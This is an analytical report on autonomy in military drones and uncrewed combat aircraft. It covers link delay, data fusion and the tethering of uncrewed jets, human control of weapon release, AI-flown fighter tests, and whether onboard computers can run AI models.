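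Shannon's limit describes what a noisy link can carry using long codes, which take time to arrive. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure, *anytime capacity*, which requires the chance that an old bit is still wrong to fall fast enough to outpace the growing error. This capacity must be at least log₂ λ. Even then, if the channel always leaves some chance of a mistake, large deviations will be more common than a bell curve would suggest.

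An onboard autopilot avoids most of this because its sensors and motors are centimetres apart. Once it has made every mode stable, the sum in the theorem has no terms, so keeping the vehicle stable takes no bits from outside. A distant operator can then send destinations instead of corrections. If a new destination arrives two seconds late, the drone stays on its old course for two extra seconds.

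Control, then, requires little data, but that data has to arrive promptly. The surveillance cameras in the previous section produce enormous amounts of data that can often wait a little, so a military could solve the problem of data volume and still have the problem of delay, or the reverse.

### Decisions in order of urgency

The same test, how long a decision can wait, applies to everything else an armed drone or aircraft has to decide. The times below are rough and overlap.

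| Decision | Time available | If the answer is late |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the vehicle stable | Tenths of a second | It crashes |
| Avoiding a collision | One to 15 seconds | It crashes |
| Evading a missile | Seconds to two minutes | The missile hits it |
| Following a target | Seconds, but often with a second chance | It has to search again |
| Choosing a target | Seconds to days | The target may escape or attack |
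| Changing the mission | Minutes to days | It wastes time and fuel |

Thirtyacre's high-speed fights began with two aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying towards each other at 450 knots each, so they would meet in 14 seconds. A small drone flying at 20 metres a second has one second to avoid a branch 20 metres ahead. In the Navy's hypothetical case, a missile detected at 20 miles leaves 15 to 20 seconds, but a turn to evade it has to be timed much more precisely.

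Automating one decision can give people more time to make another. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves from the centre to the edge of a camera view 100 metres wide in three seconds. Onboard tracking software can keep the camera on the lorry, so a person has longer to identify it.

Further down the list, there is less need to make decisions locally, and the decisions are harder to automate well. Instruments can measure whether an aircraft is level, but it takes judgment to decide whether the people in a lorry are soldiers and whether killing them is worth the risk to others nearby. Most of the decisions where a person's judgment matters most also leave the most time to get it.

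An interruption is a delay of unknown length, so it can push any of these decisions past its deadline. The vehicle has to make the first three itself. Whether it must also make the last two depends on whether they can wait until the link returns, or whether someone could have made them before take-off.

### The contested exceptions

In some kinds of fighting, choosing a target is nearly as urgent as evading a missile. During the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a case in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, against a weapon that was already attacking.

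A two-second satellite delay would still leave 88 of those 90 seconds, so the link is hardly the problem. Michael's own reason was that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what they were shooting at. That supports giving the operator better processing, and perhaps trusting the machine's judgment over the operator's, but it would apply equally to an operator sitting beside the launcher.

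Approving each shot is harder when many weapons attack at once. If thirty missiles arrive together, an operator with 90 seconds has only three seconds per missile, which leaves little time for judgement. Realistically, a person has to approve the defence as a whole, as the Phalanx's operators do when they switch on its automatic mode. A person can make that decision in advance, for a limited place and time.

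By Michael's account, Anthropic offered exceptions for both the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and he replied that exceptions don't work because nobody can predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account, and argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Michael's objection is reasonable as a complaint about contracts, but urgency can justify only exceptions, because a 90-second deadline in one mission is no evidence about the deadline in another.

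Air combat is the remaining case, and software has already flown a fighter in tests. Thirtyacre's results are good evidence against steering a dogfight by satellite. They are weaker evidence on who should decide to shoot, because the experiment left out weapons and scored only position. As remedies, Thirtyacre proposes automating the aircraft's speed and showing the pilot its predicted position, both of which leave the pilot in charge. A person could also identify the opponent before the fight begins, though that would not cover an aircraft that joins later.

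### Who sets the deadline

Critics of autonomous weapons can object that the urgency is partly a result of how the systems are designed. General Atomics, the Reaper's maker, flew one over a link that uses satellites in low orbit. Its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports that early tests showed significantly less delay and that the system can be used in all phases of flight. This is a manufacturer's claim, but physics supports the shorter delay, since a signal needs only about seven milliseconds to reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres overhead and come back down.

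There are other ways to gain time. In the Navy's example, detecting the missile at 80 miles instead of 20 gives the pilot up to about 90 more seconds. In Thirtyacre's high-speed fights, scores barely changed between delays of half a second and one second, probably because pilots could hold a steady turn. One pilot averaged 0.67 with a delay of 1.25 seconds. A munition that can circle or break off its attack gives its operator longer than one that can only dive. If a military buys the second kind and then says there is no time to ask a person, much of that shortage comes from its own choice of weapon.

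An opponent also affects how quickly decisions have to be made. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side wins. Thirtyacre found that delay in a communications link affects a fight much as slow thinking does, and that the two delays add together. Thirtyacre's simulated aircraft could outmanoeuvre its opponent, which hid part of the delay's effect. If the pilots and aircraft were equal, the side with a delay of 1.25 seconds would probably lose. So if one air force moves its decisions on board, its opponents have less time to make theirs, whether or not they wanted to automate.

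This reply is strong when the opponent is attacking or manoeuvring, but much weaker when the target is a bridge or a fuel depot, because the attacker can then choose when to strike. Many targets fall between these cases. If a missile launcher can pack up and leave in ten minutes, a person has ample time to make a decision when the picture arrives within a minute, but none when the picture takes 20 minutes to come through a ground station.

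## Fighter aircraft and their uncrewed wingmen

Air forces have traditionally dealt with delay by putting the decision-maker inside the aircraft. The F-35 shows how much software can help the pilot. The US Air Force is now building uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters, and other people or software must do the work that a pilot on board would have done.

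### Turning detections into tracks

Moving raw sensor data within an aircraft is far easier than transmitting it to another. According to Naval Aviation News, military aircraft are likely to need optical fibres that carry 25 or 100 gigabits a second, or more, between sensors and computers that may be tens of metres apart. No radio link between fighters can carry data nearly that fast, so the F-35 has to analyse its data onboard before sending any.

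Aviation Today reports an example from Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, in which 35 aircraft are flying near an F-35. The infrared sensor detects all 35 but gives only their directions. The electronic warfare system detects 22 of them, and six are in the radar's field of view. That makes 63 detections of 35 aircraft, and the software has to work out which detections are of the same aircraft.

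According to Lemons and colleagues, the software first decides whether a new measurement updates an existing track or might start a new one. It then revises the track's position, velocity and identity, along with its confidence in each. It also uses a rule that the pilot can program to check whether the evidence is good enough to declare what the object is.

A standard way to decide whether two measurements belong together is to compare the gap between them with their combined uncertainty. Suppose a track's position has a standard error of 300 metres and a new detection has one of 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres. A gap of 600 metres is only 1.2 times that, so both could easily be the same aircraft. A gap of 3 kilometres is six times that, so they almost certainly aren't. The full version compares position and velocity in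 three dimensions, which is one reason to send the 21 uncertainty numbers with each track. (The F-35's exact rule is not public.)

A threshold that is too lenient merges two fighters flying close together into one track, while one that is too strict shows a single fighter as two tracks. Lemons and colleagues report that duplicates cluttered the pilot's display, partly because so much data arrived from other F-35s, and that engineers focused the last few software versions of the development phase on this problem.

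Sharing data can also make the jets count the same evidence twice. Suppose one F-35 measures a position with a standard error of 100 metres and sends it to a second, which sends it back as part of its own picture. If the first jet treats this as an independent measurement and averages the two, it will calculate an error of 71 metres, although it has no new information. After a few more rounds, both jets would calculate a very small error for a position that was measured only once. To prevent this, each F-35 sends only what its own sensors have observed. It uses information received from others, which Frey calls "rumors", in its own picture but doesn't pass it on.

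### What leaves the jet

One of the F-35's two main data links, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), connects F-35s to each other and is built around a flight of four. Each jet fuses the others' sensor data with its own. This is especially useful for passive sensors, which detect signals without emitting any. A single infrared sensor gives a target's direction but not its distance, which two jets some way apart can find by triangulating. Frey said that pilots had successfully fired missiles "blind" in tests, using target data from other aircraft.

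The second link, Link 16, is much older, and many allied aircraft, ships and ground units can receive it. Its standard modes carry roughly 30 to 115 kilobits a second, which everyone on the network shares. MADL has no official public capacity figure, though Aviation Today reports that it can carry more data than other links.

Even Link 16 is fast enough to send tracks. A track's motion and uncertainty can be described with 27 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the tracks for all 35 aircraft in Frey's example total about 30 kilobits. One frame from the F-35's targeting camera, at eight bits per detector element, is 8,400 kilobits. At 115 kilobits a second, Link 16 would take about a quarter of a second to send all the tracks and more than a minute to send the frame.

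Sending less data makes it more important that the recipient interprets it correctly. Greg Lemons, Lockheed Martin's expert on the F-35's mission systems, told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves so much leeway that data meant to help another aircraft can confuse its software. The F-35 team therefore flew with a receiving box to see what data other aircraft would receive.

MADL is also harder for an enemy to detect than Link 16. It sends a narrow beam towards the aircraft that needs the data, while Link 16 usually transmits in all directions, although its rapid hopping between frequencies makes it hard to jam. But fewer aircraft can use MADL. Aviation Today reports that the Air Force dropped plans to fit it to the F-22, and that adding it to other fighters would be expensive and cumbersome. An F-35 therefore has to use the more detectable Link 16 to share data with most of its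 allies.

### Why a stealth aircraft limits its own transmissions

A stealth aircraft has reason to transmit little even when nobody is jamming it. Because a radar signal must travel to the aircraft and back, the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so detection range is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects radar. Cutting the reflection by a factor of 10,000 cuts the range by a factor of ten, for example from 300 kilometres to 30.

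Unlike a radar echo, a jet's radio signal travels only one way to an enemy receiver, so its power falls with the square of distance. The jet's stealthy shape does not hide this signal. If an enemy receiver can detect it at 300 kilometres, one careless message undoes most of the benefit of that shape.

A directional antenna makes a transmission much harder to detect from outside its main beam. If the signal there is 1,000 times weaker, the distance at which a listener can pick it up falls by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), in this example from 300 kilometres to less than ten. A listener inside the beam may still detect it. The F-35's electronic warfare system locates transmitters, and several F-35s can do so together, so its designers have good reason to expect an enemy to try the same.

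The limit on a stealth aircraft's communication is partly a choice, because the pilot may prefer not to transmit even when the link has spare capacity. Receiving is much safer, since the jet can pick up tracks and orders without revealing itself. But an aircraft controlled from elsewhere has to keep transmitting, because its operator needs to know what its sensors detect.

### Taking the pilot out

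An F-35 displays a fused sensor picture to the pilot, who still has a lot of work to do. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues), four Air Force officers, including test pilots, describe how displays sometimes show friends as enemies, enemies as friends, or aircraft that aren't there. A good pilot notices that the picture is unreliable, looks for more information and changes the plan. This takes no bandwidth because the pilot is in the cockpit.

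Without a pilot, the aircraft would have to send the same picture by radio to a person who can interpret it, or interpret it with onboard software. Limits on sending data therefore create a need for autonomy.

The Air Force has chosen a compromise in which a pilot in a nearby fighter can send the uncrewed jet a short order, and onboard software works out how to carry it out. The pilot already has a fused picture from the fighter's sensors and links. This arrangement needs far less data than remote piloting and leaves much of the interpretation to a human, but it also keeps a person and a working link in the system.

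The Air Force keeps the requirements for that link secret. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe told reporters that the service had worked out the communications, sensors and weapons it needed, but the specifics were classified. He described the planned autonomy as modest: "We did not swing for the fences. We went for a base hit."

### How a CCA works

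The programme's two lead aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype). Each runs two kinds of software. *Flight autonomy* handles takeoff, path-following and landing, and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. *Mission autonomy* turns a general instruction into tactics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), one vendor's mission software is supposed to do things such as reroute around a no-fly zone or respond to an obstacle.

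The Air Force keeps mission software separate from flight software so that it can change tactics without altering the software that flies the aircraft. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how mission software connects to the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) explains that any vendor's software should run on any aircraft that follows the standard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's mission software on 24 February 2026 and switched to a second system without landing.

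The operator gives tactical orders. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot told an older drone, standing in for a CCA, to manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a patrol and carry out simulated engagements. The pilot did not steer the drone. By the previous section's reasoning, such orders can tolerate a delay of a second or two, because the drone makes the fast corrections on board.

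*An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that at first, pilots who tried the system asked for as much information and control as possible. They asked for less as they gained confidence, mostly through repetition in virtual environments. Receiving less reduces their workload and presumably the radio traffic. But a pilot with less data is less likely to notice a mistake, so it matters a great deal whether the simulations that built the pilot's confidence were realistic.

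### The flights of 2026 and a crash

In February, Collins Aerospace's mission software controlled a General Atomics YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands. *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in May a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to command an airborne drone beyond line of sight. By September the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters, although Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described actual teaming trials as still to come.

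The October flight of an F-22 with a YFQ-44A went further because both real aircraft were flying, though the combat was still simulated. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the Air Force intends to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually 1,000.

The programme also lost a YFQ-42A, which crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

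In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander says General Atomics' standard autopilot, for drones that don't manoeuvre hard, has made almost 700,000 flights, while the new fighter version had made about 43. The fighter version uses non-linear inversion, which starts from the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control settings that will produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the settings will be wrong too.

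The failure was therefore in flight autonomy, which is usually considered the easier part, and we can learn little from it about the mission software. But it does show that experience with one kind of aircraft doesn't automatically transfer to another. A better data link wouldn't have removed the fault, which was in an onboard calculation.

### The live shot and the rule on weapons

In July 2026 the Air Force revealed that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes Anduril as saying that the jet took off, its software received a target track, an operator tasked it to engage, and it fired. The target existed only as data. Breaking Defense calls the missile live, while C4ISRNET describes it as inert. Australia had gone further in December 2025, when its MQ-28 drone fired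 the same type of missile at a real target drone.

The test showed that the chain from order to launch works. It provides little evidence about whether the jet could have found the target itself, because another source supplied the track. C4ISRNET reports that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told a Mitchell Institute roundtable that the first batch of CCAs are all weapons carriers and that sensors could come with the second. For now, the uncrewed jet depends on other aircraft for much of the information that an F-35's sensors and data fusion give its pilot.

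The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." Only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

If that rule holds, a drone that has lost its link can't start an attack, however good its software is. In Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024), Kendall said that armed CCAs needed tight control and line-of-sight communications, and that a CCA that lost its link would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight". He has since left office, and the Air Force's announcement of the live-fire test doesn't cover what happens when the link fails, so the default may have changed.

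The rule is harder to interpret because, in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Who selects the target depends on how wide those parameters are. If the pilot picks out one track and tells the drone to fire when in range, the pilot has selected the target, even if the link fails before launch. If the pilot approves any hostile aircraft within a certain area for the next ten minutes, the drone selects the targets. In US policy terms, the first case is semi-autonomous and the second is much closer to an autonomous weapon. Both could fit White's description, so the Air Force should say which one it means if it wants the public to rely on its rule.

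### How fragile is the tether?

Browne and colleagues regard the dependence on a nearby pilot as a retreat. They point out that senior leaders in early 2023 wanted CCAs that could operate "untethered" amid heavy electronic interference, but about 18 months later Kendall was describing tight control. They argue that a tethered drone gives up the ability that was supposed to justify it, adds to the workload of a pilot in combat, and makes the controlling aircraft a more valuable target. Kendall had spoken of three to five drones per fighter and then of "bigger numbers". A missile that shoots down a fighter controlling five drones may remove six aircraft from the battle.

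Other aircraft could take over the drones, and Jobe said in 2022 that several types should be able to work with them. However, the aircraft taking over would need a link to the drones and a crew with time to spare.

Jamming is less of a problem when the drone flies close to the fighter, because the link between them is short. Suppose a drone is 20 kilometres from the fighter and 200 kilometres from a jammer. The jammer then needs 100 times the fighter's power to match its signal at the drone, and directional antennas can add to the fighter's advantage. If the drone flies ahead until it is equally far from both, the advantage from distance is gone. The link is therefore most vulnerable when the drone flies into areas where the Air Force would rather not send a person.

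*Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours directing CCAs from command centres on missions that need concentration and unity of effort. This would reduce the pilot's workload but bring back the long communication links that the Air Force was trying to avoid. Anduril described the July test as a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, which may mean that the operator was already over the horizon, or only that the target was.

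Browne and colleagues underrate the usefulness of a drone that depends on a communications link. It can carry extra missiles, and commanders can send it into danger more readily than a person. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, says that a CCA costs a third as much as an F-35A, or roughly $28 million based on the F-35A's average of about $83 million. The drone offers these benefits while the link works, but loses them if it has to go home every time the link fails, so the Air Force needs to know how often the link will fail.

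### Fighters flown by AI

Researchers have also tested whether software can do the pilot's own job. In 2020 DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated one-on-one dogfights. The agent received its opponent's exact position, speed and direction, information the human pilot did not have.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then flew such agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. This was the jet Kendall flew in during 2024. He called the result "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. He later recalled that the testers collected data during a flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day.

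Browne and colleagues report that the aircraft could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely or land by itself. The Air Force had announced that nobody touched the controls during the whole flight, and corrected its press release after they asked about it. Their most important point is that the AI steered from on board but relied on a data link to locate its opponent, which continuously transmitted its own position. An enemy won't do that in a real fight, so the test left out locating the opponent, the part of the task that becomes hardest when communications fail.

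ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to handle larger fights at longer range, where software has to work with uncertain information. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that a new series of flights began in 2026, with an AI agent controlling an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. These tests should be more informative than a dogfight if the agent has to find its opponent with the jet's own sensors.

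### The doubts of Air Force authors

*Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt that fully autonomous fighters are near. The first is perception. Software for driverless cars still makes mistakes on mapped streets, while an air battle can stretch over hundreds of miles, with an enemy trying to deceive every sensor.

The second problem is a lack of data. According to the article, American aircraft have shot down crewed fighters on only two documented occasions since 1999, most recently in 2017, so there is little real combat to learn from. Simulations can produce any amount of data, but only about situations their designers thought of. Software can perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions. The article cites a breast cancer detection system whose accuracy dropped from 93 to 70 percent at a different hospital.

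The third is deliberate deception. In one experiment, changes too small for people to notice made software misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 percent of the time. In another test, US Marines got past a surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box or pretending to be trees.

Waymo's cars were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel when Browne and colleagues wrote that the company had yet to deploy driverless cars successfully. Their claim that the most advanced algorithms could only "regurgitate training data in complex ways" is also hard to defend now. Human pilots, too, have almost no experience of shooting down other aircraft and can fall for decoys.

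But someone can think highly of AI in general and still raise the objection about perception, because it concerns what the tests measured. In the simulated dogfights, the ACE flights and the CCA live shot, the software was told where the target was. Those results are evidence that onboard control and the launch sequence work. Evidence that a fighter can choose its own targets would have to come from tests in which the software must find and identify an opponent that is hiding.

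The same gap affects the case for CCAs. Kendall said that in simulations, fighters with CCAs beat those without them and lose no crewed aircraft. These simulations have real pilots in cockpits, which makes them more persuasive than purely computerised ones. But Browne and colleagues warn that simulated drones often have perfect knowledge of the battle, and that real ones would need more supervision.

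Kendall wants CCAs to take part in Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat exercise in Nevada, and worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to back away. Browne and colleagues also want more realistic demonstrations. If the opposing side in such an exercise jammed the links and did not disclose its positions, the Air Force could measure how often its drones return to base and how many tracks from the drones that stay are wrong.

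## What a computer on board can run

A drone that loses its link can use only the computer it carries. An uncrewed jet has the room, electrical power and budget for a powerful computer, but a quadcopter that fits in a soldier's rucksack doesn't, so it can't run most well-known AI models.

### Weight, power, heat and money

A chip weighs little by itself. Packaging can make it ten times heavier, according to *Onboard AI*, a 2023 study by Miller and Lohn from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A powerful chip also needs a bigger battery.

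*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), which proposes a low-power planning chip, puts the usual power budget for all of a drone's computing at under 10 watts. Its claim that 55 watts of planning hardware would cut flight time about tenfold is true only of a tiny drone that flies on about 6 watts. A drone that needs 200 watts to fly would lose about a fifth of its flight time to the same hardware, which is still a large loss for one function.

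Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down to prevent damage. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on civilian drones, warns that this makes response times irregular when the aircraft has the least margin for error.

Memory is scarce too. Nvidia's Jetson computers are the most widely used for onboard AI. AVweb's *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* reports that the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which the delivery company Wing is considering, has 8 GB of memory. *VLA-HWBench*, a study of AI models for robots by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), reports that the much larger Jetson AGX Thor has 128 GB but draws 40 to 130 watts.

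Cost matters most for drones that destroy themselves when they attack. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. A much more expensive computer is hard to justify on an aircraft that will fly only once.

Even the Air Force's uncrewed jets face some of these limits. *CCA Challenge* (Wolfe, 2024) quotes a General Atomics executive who says sensor processing alone needs 20 to 25 trillion calculations a second, in an aircraft meant to cost $30 million or less. A Jetson Thor can do up to 258 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers but only about 8 trillion with 32-bit numbers, so whether one would be enough depends on the precision the sensor software needs.

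### Why memory speed limits a language model

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of numbers. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer has to read essentially all the parameters from memory, and then it reads them all again for the next one. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ model size

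Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. Four bits are half a byte, so the model takes up 4 GB. If the computer reads its memory at 200 GB a second, it can go through the model 50 times a second and write at most 50 tokens. A two-second answer can then be no longer than 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, the size of that part sets the speed, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.)

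A real system can come close to this limit. Xu and colleagues timed 18 vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. One of them, VLA-0, has 3.75 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 7.5 GB. The Jetson Thor reads 273 GB a second, so the limit is about 36 tokens a second. VLA-0 took 6.3 seconds to generate the 208 tokens that encode its movements, or about 33 a second.

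The rule doesn't apply to models that produce many movements together. GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion parameters, nearly as many as VLA-0, but Xu and colleagues found it 53 times faster. It is faster because it refines a whole batch of movements in a few steps. Across all the models they tested on the Jetson, the number of parameters explained only 9 percent of the variation in delay. Engineers can therefore make steering fast without making the model much smaller. Reasoning in words is harder to speed up, and it took about 91 percent of the time in two models that reason before they act.

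A drone can run quick and slow tasks at different rates. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes an AI model for drones that, on an older Jetson, produces a steering command in 51 milliseconds and a one-sentence description of the scene in 150 milliseconds. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels about 1.5 metres before the command is ready and 4.5 metres before the description is. The model spends most of the 51 milliseconds processing the image and the instruction, and the rule for writing tokens does not include that time.

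Memory speed also explains much of the gap between a drone's computer and a data centre's. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that one model would take at least 108 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card and 340 on a Jetson Thor. The Jetson can do slightly more calculations per second, but the desktop card reads memory more than six times as fast. The desktop card is also rated at 575 watts, against the Jetson's 130.

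*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia researchers, extends the comparison to the B100, a data-centre chip that reads memory about 30 times as fast as the Thor. The researchers calculate that a robot model with 2.7 billion parameters could run 19 times a second on the Thor and 314 times a second on the B100. A version with 81 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would not fit on the Thor but could run almost ten times a second on the B100. These are best-case speeds, since real software reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed when the researchers checked their method against another card.

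### What has changed since 2023

Miller and Lohn's study shows how quickly some of these limits have changed. They compared the published requirements of leading AI models with the hardware on drones, satellites and cars, using data up to December 2022. For small drones, they looked at YOLOv7, a family of programs that find and label objects in images. The largest version scored about 57 percent on a standard test of precision, but needed chips that were too heavy and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest version was 25 times smaller and could run on board, but scored only 38.7 percent.

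Open-source detectors were judged not reliable enough for automatic targeting, even with extra training. Language models seemed even less feasible on board, because even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models could use all the capacity of many powerful data-centre chips.

Language models of a given ability have since become much smaller, and small computers have improved. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* (2026) gives a speed of 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a computer small enough for many drones. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes 11 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 330 metres. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 GB of memory, but on a desktop graphics card.

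The gap between onboard and laboratory object detectors has hardly closed, though both kinds of detector may have improved. The two YOLOv7 scores were about a third apart, and Steckler puts the gap at roughly 30 percent in 2026. Miller and Lohn had described roughly this outcome, in which onboard hardware improves but the gap persists because the best models keep growing.

However, the main bottleneck has shifted from processing speed to memory speed. Miller and Lohn named processing speed as the primary constraint, which made sense for detectors that analyse a whole image in one pass. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) found that up to 75 percent of one robot model's delay on two generations of Jetson came from generating its actions, a step limited by memory speed. A chip advertised as doing more calculations per second may therefore run such a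 model no faster.

### When today's best models might fit

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives the most direct estimate of how long the gap will last in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (November 2026). The study compares the abilities and speed of general-purpose AI with those of human drone operators. It also weighs the computing that models need against the size, weight and power that drones can support, and extrapolates the trend in model efficiency.

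GovAI finds a trade-off between capability and speed. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Large general-purpose models can weigh context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not yet been shown to perform reliably in changing conditions. Neither kind matches a human operator. GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive drones and on drones that use computing power located elsewhere. It still expects militaries to field less robust systems, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces.

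GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. To fit in the 8 GB of a Jetson Orin Nano 2, it would have to halve in size about six times, which means once every six months over three years or once every two months over one year. To fit in the Jetson Thor's 128 GB, it would need to halve only about twice, so large drones will probably get such models first.

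GovAI's estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model. The drone would also have to perform its tasks well and quickly enough, and memory size is a poor guide to either. An 8 GB model can write at most 25 tokens a second if its memory delivers 200 GB a second. At that rate, writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes 80 seconds, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 2.4 kilometres in that time.

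*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tests small models on written descriptions of situations a drone might face, but a good score doesn't show that a model would work on a real drone. Each description states the altitude and battery level, whereas a real drone has to get them from sensors that may be noisy or broken. The test also ends when the model answers, so it doesn't show what the drone would do next. The researchers' next priority is to get one of the models running properly on an edge device.

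Reporting from Ukraine a year earlier had put more of the blame on hardware. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) relays a Kyiv Independent investigation that found full autonomy "well out of reach" because of the limited computing power a small drone can carry, not because of software. Hardware was certainly a limit, but GovAI's findings suggest a better chip alone would not have been enough.

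The best model that would fit may also be unavailable to a given military. GovAI notes that leading American companies keep their models' parameters private and may refuse to let the models run in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is cloud-only, which rules out onboard use. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese. GovAI therefore suggests that American companies consider building compact models for the military. It also advises the Pentagon to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future, which is sensible because AI models may be small enough to run on a drone before they work well enough to replace its pilot.

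### Borrowing a bigger computer

With a good link, a remote server can give a drone an answer faster than its onboard computer can, even counting the time to send the data. Jiang and colleagues calculate that their 2.7-billion-parameter model takes 53 milliseconds on an onboard Jetson Thor. Sending the images over a 5G mobile network to a nearby B100 server and getting the answer back takes 28 milliseconds. Over 4G it takes 73 milliseconds, or 273 if the server is in a distant data centre.

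The 4G figures imply that each request carries about 47 kilobytes of images. The jammed channel from the earlier example, at 0.14 Mbit/s, would take 2.7 seconds to send that much. Jamming could therefore make the faster option fifty times slower than the onboard computer.

Splitting a single model between a server and a robot is often slower than running all of it on board. If the server runs the large part that interprets images and the robot runs the small part that generates movements, the server has to send the robot about 15 megabytes of intermediate results each time, which takes 258 milliseconds over 5G. Dividing the work by task is better, because an instruction is much smaller than a model's internal data.

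| Arrangement | Link it depends on | What is left if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| All computing on the drone | None | Everything, but with a small model |
| Large planner elsewhere, small model on the drone | A link whenever the plan has to change | The drone follows its last plan |
| Larger vehicle nearby does the computing | A short link, nearly all the time | Basic flight and whatever runs on board |
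| Servers in a forward container | A link to the ground, nearly all the time | The same, for every drone that uses the container |
| Only hard cases go to a larger model or a person | A link at unpredictable moments | The small model decides, or the drone gives up |

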